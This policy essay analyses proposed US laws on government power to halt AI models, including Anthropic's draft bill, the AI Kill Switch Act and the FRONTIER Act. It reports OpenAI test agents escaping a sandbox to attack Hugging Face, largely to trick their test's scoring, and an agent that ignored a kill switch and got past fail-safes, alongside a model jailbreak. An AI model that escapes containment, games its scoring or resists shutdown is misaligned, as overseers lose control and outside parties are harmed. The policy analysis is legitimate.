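### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's account of the report, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

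Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If they reported an imminent risk, the department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A company that ignored the judge's order could be held in contempt of court.

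The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Homeland Security could not then issue the orders that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow, so Congress would have to decide which bill prevails before passing both.

It is less clear whether the draft would have prevented the June restrictions. Commerce imposed those itself, and formally it only required a license for foreign users. According to Baker Botts, Commerce could act under the draft only by asking a judge. If so, Anthropic could have argued that an export control with the effect of a shutdown was an attempt to bypass the court.

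Much of the criticism is that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had opposed displacing state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the draft overrides more state law than the FRONTIER Act and has weaker enforcement. He suspects that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government that can't enforce rules against anyone. He also quotes the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the draft "astonishingly bad".

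Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and liked its provisions for continuous auditing and for auditors' access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways. It would give officials almost no power to write detailed rules, and it would weaken their emergency authority to shut a model down. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them.

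Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He argued that the company had to address state regulation because some members of Congress would not support a bill that didn't limit it. He promised to revise the language to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

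Cimino also described the blocking power more broadly than the press reports did. He said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. Officials could meet that standard in Larkfield's case by showing that its model writes working attack code and that its filter fails. Under the wording in the press reports, they would also have to show that a disaster was imminent.

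Anthropic has an interest in this debate because it lost its two best models to an official's letter, and its draft would require the government to go through a judge before issuing another such order. A court might still be the right body to decide, but the trade with the states is worthwhile only if Commerce could use the power it got in return.

### Bills in the Senate

On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill on mandatory safety reviews. He requested unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner promised to keep trying. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection does not show how a vote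 would have gone.

Another bill had failed in the same way two weeks earlier. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company rather than the government. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the danger first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

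The House bill from Lieu and Moran partly addresses Paul's objection, since its cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most software. But a large medical-software company that sold a product based on a frontier model could still be covered. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know what hospitals would lose. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but does not repeat this requirement for individual orders.

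Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send in government auditors. They were also debating what role the federal courts should have if the government wanted to block an unsafe model, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. A duty of care would help with a developer that never looks for flaws, because officials could ask for proof of its precautions without knowing of any particular danger. But the talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

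The most severe American proposal would apply to a whole class of systems, regardless of how their developers behaved. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to permanently ban the development and deployment of "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, which leaves room for dispute over which models qualify.

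### The proposals of November 30

Six weeks after his company's draft became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a considerably stronger law. He proposed five rules, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
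2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

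The last rule would deal with an unaddressed risk more directly than the company's draft does, because officials could compare what a model can do with how well its developer has protected it, and would not need to predict an attack soon. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. That is hard to reconcile with a draft that overrides state laws. Either Anthropic has changed its position, or Amodei was describing what he wants and the draft contains what he thinks Congress will accept. He would keep ordinary liability for damage even when a company has followed all the rules.

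OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours later, calling for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios. Measuring capability "relative to people" would be hard, because a model can be far better than any human at finding software flaws and worse than most people at another task.

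David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. This objection depends on which developers the rules cover. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that build very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. If Amodei's new rules had the same thresholds, a start-up below them would not bear these costs.

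Britain has begun a similar discussion. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 18 report from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes a section on a power to stop. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. Neither the report nor the call for a pact gives British officials the power to order a developer to stop, and a pact would need national laws to enforce it.

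The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the November elections and public concern had made a safety law more likely. President Trump had suggested in September that existing powers were enough. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported | FRONTIER Act, July text |
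|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Imminent catastrophic risk", with the same harm figures as Anthropic's draft |
| Who decides? | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Commerce |
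| Proof | A determination, with no stated standard | Evidence that persuades the judge | Preliminary determination for a provisional order; written finding for a final one |
| Measures | From cutting off one account to a full shutdown | Suspension of the model | Restriction or suspension |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Contempt of court | Up to $10 million a day, with criminal penalties possible |
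| Review | Reconsideration within days of the order; appeals court | A judge decides before the model stops | Hearing on request |

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Anthropic and claimed that the AI Kill Switch Act addresses both of the summer's main episodes. The bill's text doesn't support that claim for Fable 5. Amazon's researchers showed that a user could get past the model's safeguards, but nobody has publicly reported that the model resisted a shutdown, hid anything from its monitors, pursued a goal of its own, or caused deaths or large losses. The researchers were also looking for flaws, which probably counts as structured testing.

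The main dispute between Anthropic and the government would therefore hardly matter under this bill. Even if the flaw opened up all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, as officials say, the bill would not count a dangerous ability alone as an incident. The result would change if someone had used the jailbreak in an attack that did $100 million in damage, though lawyers could still argue over whether the model's conduct was "unintended" when it did what the attacker asked.

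Under Anthropic's draft, the test is risk, so the severity of the flaw would matter a great deal. Commerce would have no case if the company is right that the model exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. But if officials are right, a judge could plausibly find that an attack might cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Commerce would still have had to prove that this was imminent, and the government has published nothing to suggest that anyone was preparing an attack. The single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos could have helped if officials had evidence for it. Commerce would also have had to show that no milder measure would have been enough. Anthropic's source says the company never refused a fix, while Sacks says it did. A judge could have asked both sides for records of the June 12 calls, which the public has not seen.

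The baseline a model is compared against could also decide whether the law applies. Like California's law, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) makes an exception for information that is already public, but not for what a rival's model can already do. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws. If the draft kept this rule, Anthropic would not be exempted by its evidence that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, though it would be by evidence that the vulnerabilities were already in public databases.

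The FRONTIER Act comes closest to allowing what the government did in June. Commerce could have issued a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without going to a judge first. But it would have needed to identify an imminent catastrophic risk and would normally have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the flaw. A request to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, if Anthropic's source described it accurately, would be a poor substitute for notice and a chance to fix the flaw.

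### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI Kill Switch Act fits this case better, because OpenAI's agents did something the company had not told them to do. But they did it during a test, and the bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers were plainly outside OpenAI's control. It does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on its test when they attacked. The government could reply that, at least for legal purposes, a test ends when the system escapes from it.

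The government's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could avoid the law by calling a dangerous experiment a test. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends when a system reaches anything or anyone outside the test without permission.

A loss of control would be harder to show if a court accepted FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's view that the agents were following instructions. But most often the agents joined the attack to trick the test's scoring, which OpenAI clearly did not intend. No one would have to prove $100 million in damage.

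OpenAI might raise a third objection, that the bill doesn't cover the research model behind most of the attack, since it was never offered to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was on sale, so the bill would probably allow an order about that model. An order about the research model could depend on whether a court considered OpenAI's business as a whole or each model separately.

Even if the government won all these arguments, an order could have prevented the attack only if officials had acted on an earlier escape. By July 20, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, the agents had already left Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI was shutting down its tests. The Secretary could have verified the shutdown and perhaps kept the models off until somebody had checked the sandbox. But if the escape that OpenAI's staff saw in late May counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to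 report it by mid-June, and the Secretary could have ordered the tests to stop before the attack. Whether that escape counted depends on the meaning of "structured testing".

Tom's Hardware describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes until staff stopped it manually. If this happened outside a test, it would be enough to permit an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic's draft would permit an order only if the agent also threatened a disaster.

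Anthropic's draft would probably not have led the government to stop a model after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in was serious, but the known damage was far below $1 billion, and Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has reached the draft's harm levels. Under the draft, Commerce would consider what could have happened next, so it might have pointed to the stored secrets that the agents could read in OpenAI's own systems. That argument would be reasonable if the secrets gave access to payment networks or power grids, but not if they opened only test servers. Commerce would also have had to explain why the danger was still imminent after OpenAI had begun to shut the agents down.

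Anthropic's draft would give up state laws on reporting and outside evaluation and gain little in return, because its power to stop a model fits neither episode. The draft also gives Commerce no milder order for serious cases, such as one to keep a test closed until an outsider has checked the sandbox. That gap would remain even if, as Anthropic could argue, government should halt a model only in an extreme case and 2026 had none. The power Cimino described, which focuses on capabilities and safeguards, would have been much more useful in July.

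### How officials could misuse the power

A government could misuse a power to stop dangerous models by threatening to stop harmless ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in a commentary that the executive can already, in practice, restrict a model without publishing reasons or meeting any defined threshold, and believes that this leaves companies with no way to appeal. The claim about appeals is too strong, since an Anthropic customer sued in June. But the case ended without a ruling once access was restored, and a company that does not know why the government restricted its product will struggle to show that the reason was unlawful.

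Vague standards worry people on the left as well. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration about "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by listing the incidents that count, but some of its terms are still loose. A chatbot that gives an answer its developer did not want could arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, and "another high-stakes context" could be read very broadly.

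Loose terms make favoritism easier. Suppose agents from Larkfield and a rival both ignore an instruction in the same week. If the Secretary shuts down Larkfield, which has criticized the president, but only asks the rival for a report, each decision might be defensible on its own. Larkfield could prove unfair treatment only by comparing the two, which would require records of the rival's case. The bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from public-records laws, which protects trade secrets but would also keep Larkfield from making that comparison. An inspector or a congressional committee with access to both files could make it.

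In a June essay, Amodei asked for guarantees against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). This was before the Commerce Department acted against his company. His draft relies on a judge, who has no reason to favor the developers the White House likes.

Officials can also influence a developer by threatening sanctions, without issuing an order. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato. The think tank calls this jawboning, which means using the threat of sanctions to get an agreement that is voluntary only in name. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June fits this description fairly well. So does Anthropic's promise, made while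 its models were under restriction, to work with officials on future releases. One drawback of this approach is that the public cannot tell whether either company would have agreed anyway.

Cato bases its free-speech argument on the many ways people use AI to express themselves. It warns that a president could invoke safety to punish a company whose model seems "too woke" or spreads what officials consider misinformation. It also points out that the FTC intends to treat ideological bias as a deceptive practice in some cases. The risk of such abuse is a good reason to define the triggers narrowly, but it is a weak argument against having any power at all. An order to stop Larkfield's model from writing code to poison a city's water does not depend on anyone's opinions. An order to shut down the whole model is more troubling, because it also stops customers from using it to write essays, stories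 and political arguments. A court could reasonably ask why officials did not just block the code.

Refusing to pass a law would not remove the danger of misuse, because officials would still have the export controls they used in June. LawAI, Bullock's institute, made this point about the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published before the FRONTIER Act. LawAI argued that the Fable episode showed that national-security risks need to be handled in a transparent and legally sound way. But it opposed passing the draft as written, and wanted a version that would displace less state law and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

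### What safeguards cost in speed

Requiring written reasons would be the least burdensome change. An official who has decided to shut down a model should be able to write a page explaining what it did and which trigger it met. If the danger is only hours away, the law could allow a day or two after the order for this, with a secret annex for intelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it does not require that the company receive a copy. With a page of reasons in June, Anthropic would have known which flaw to repair, and everyone else would have known why the order also covered Mythos 5.

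An independent test takes longer. Repeating one jailbreak may take a day, but checking whether the resulting code works on real industrial software could take a week or more. Officials can avoid most of the delay by restricting the dangerous use while the test runs, and should lift the restriction at once if the test finds nothing. The law would have to guarantee testers access in advance, because negotiating a confidentiality agreement could take up the first week of an emergency.

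A time limit does not delay the first order, but its length matters. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders last up to 45 days. Commerce withdrew its June controls after 18 days, so that limit would not have shortened them. A ten-day limit would have required the department to produce more evidence or lift the controls by June 22. A real danger could outlast the deadline, so officials need a way to renew the order if they can show what they have learned since issuing it.

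The hardest choice is whether a judge should review a halt before or after it takes effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone will use Larkfield's flaw in an attack that does $1 billion of harm, and that halting the model would prevent it. Each day of delay then costs an expected $10 million, so waiting three days for a judge's approval costs an expected $30 million. If the government can act first, a mistaken halt costs Larkfield and its customers $5 million a day, or $35 million if a judge takes a week to overturn it.

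Let m be the share of proposed halts that are mistaken, and assume that the judge catches every mistake. Going to court first is better when:

35 × m > 30 × (1 − m)

That is true if m is above about 46%. If the daily chance of an attack is only 0.1%, the delay costs $3 million, and going to court first is better if more than about 8% of the halts would be mistaken. There is therefore time for a judge to review a halt first when the danger is slow-moving, but usually not when it is fast-moving. Anthropic's draft does nearly the opposite, requiring a judge's approval only for risks that are already imminent.

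The gap narrows if judges move quickly. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within a day, and in extreme cases before hearing the other side. With a one-day wait and the higher chance of attack, going to court first would be better if more than about 22% of the halts were mistaken. For a frontier model, a ruling that fast would depend on the judge's access to experts, since few judges could evaluate a jailbreak overnight alone.

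Reviewing an order after it is issued doesn't delay the order, but the review has to be fast to be useful. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's timetable, a company that received an order on June 12 would have had an answer from the Secretary by June 19. This is better than what Anthropic got, but the same official who issued the order would be judging it, and silence would count as a refusal. The appeals court would be independent, but the bill sets no deadline for it. A court deadline of perhaps a week would help a wrongly accused company more than the right to petition the Secretary.

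A graduated response need not cause delay if officials can go straight to the right step. The AI Kill Switch Act allows this, because an order only has to be proportionate. A law that made officials try every milder measure first could waste weeks. In Larkfield's case, they could order the dangerous topic blocked on the first day, and order a full shutdown only if users got around the block. This would also limit the damage from a mistake, since the rest of the model would stay available.

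None of these safeguards would have applied to the delay of GPT-5.6, because the government made a request and issued no order. OpenAI had no written decision to challenge, and the request had no expiry date. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing, state whether the developer may refuse, and send a copy to the relevant committees. Complying would take officials an afternoon, and the requirement would make it harder for them to present a threat as a voluntary request.
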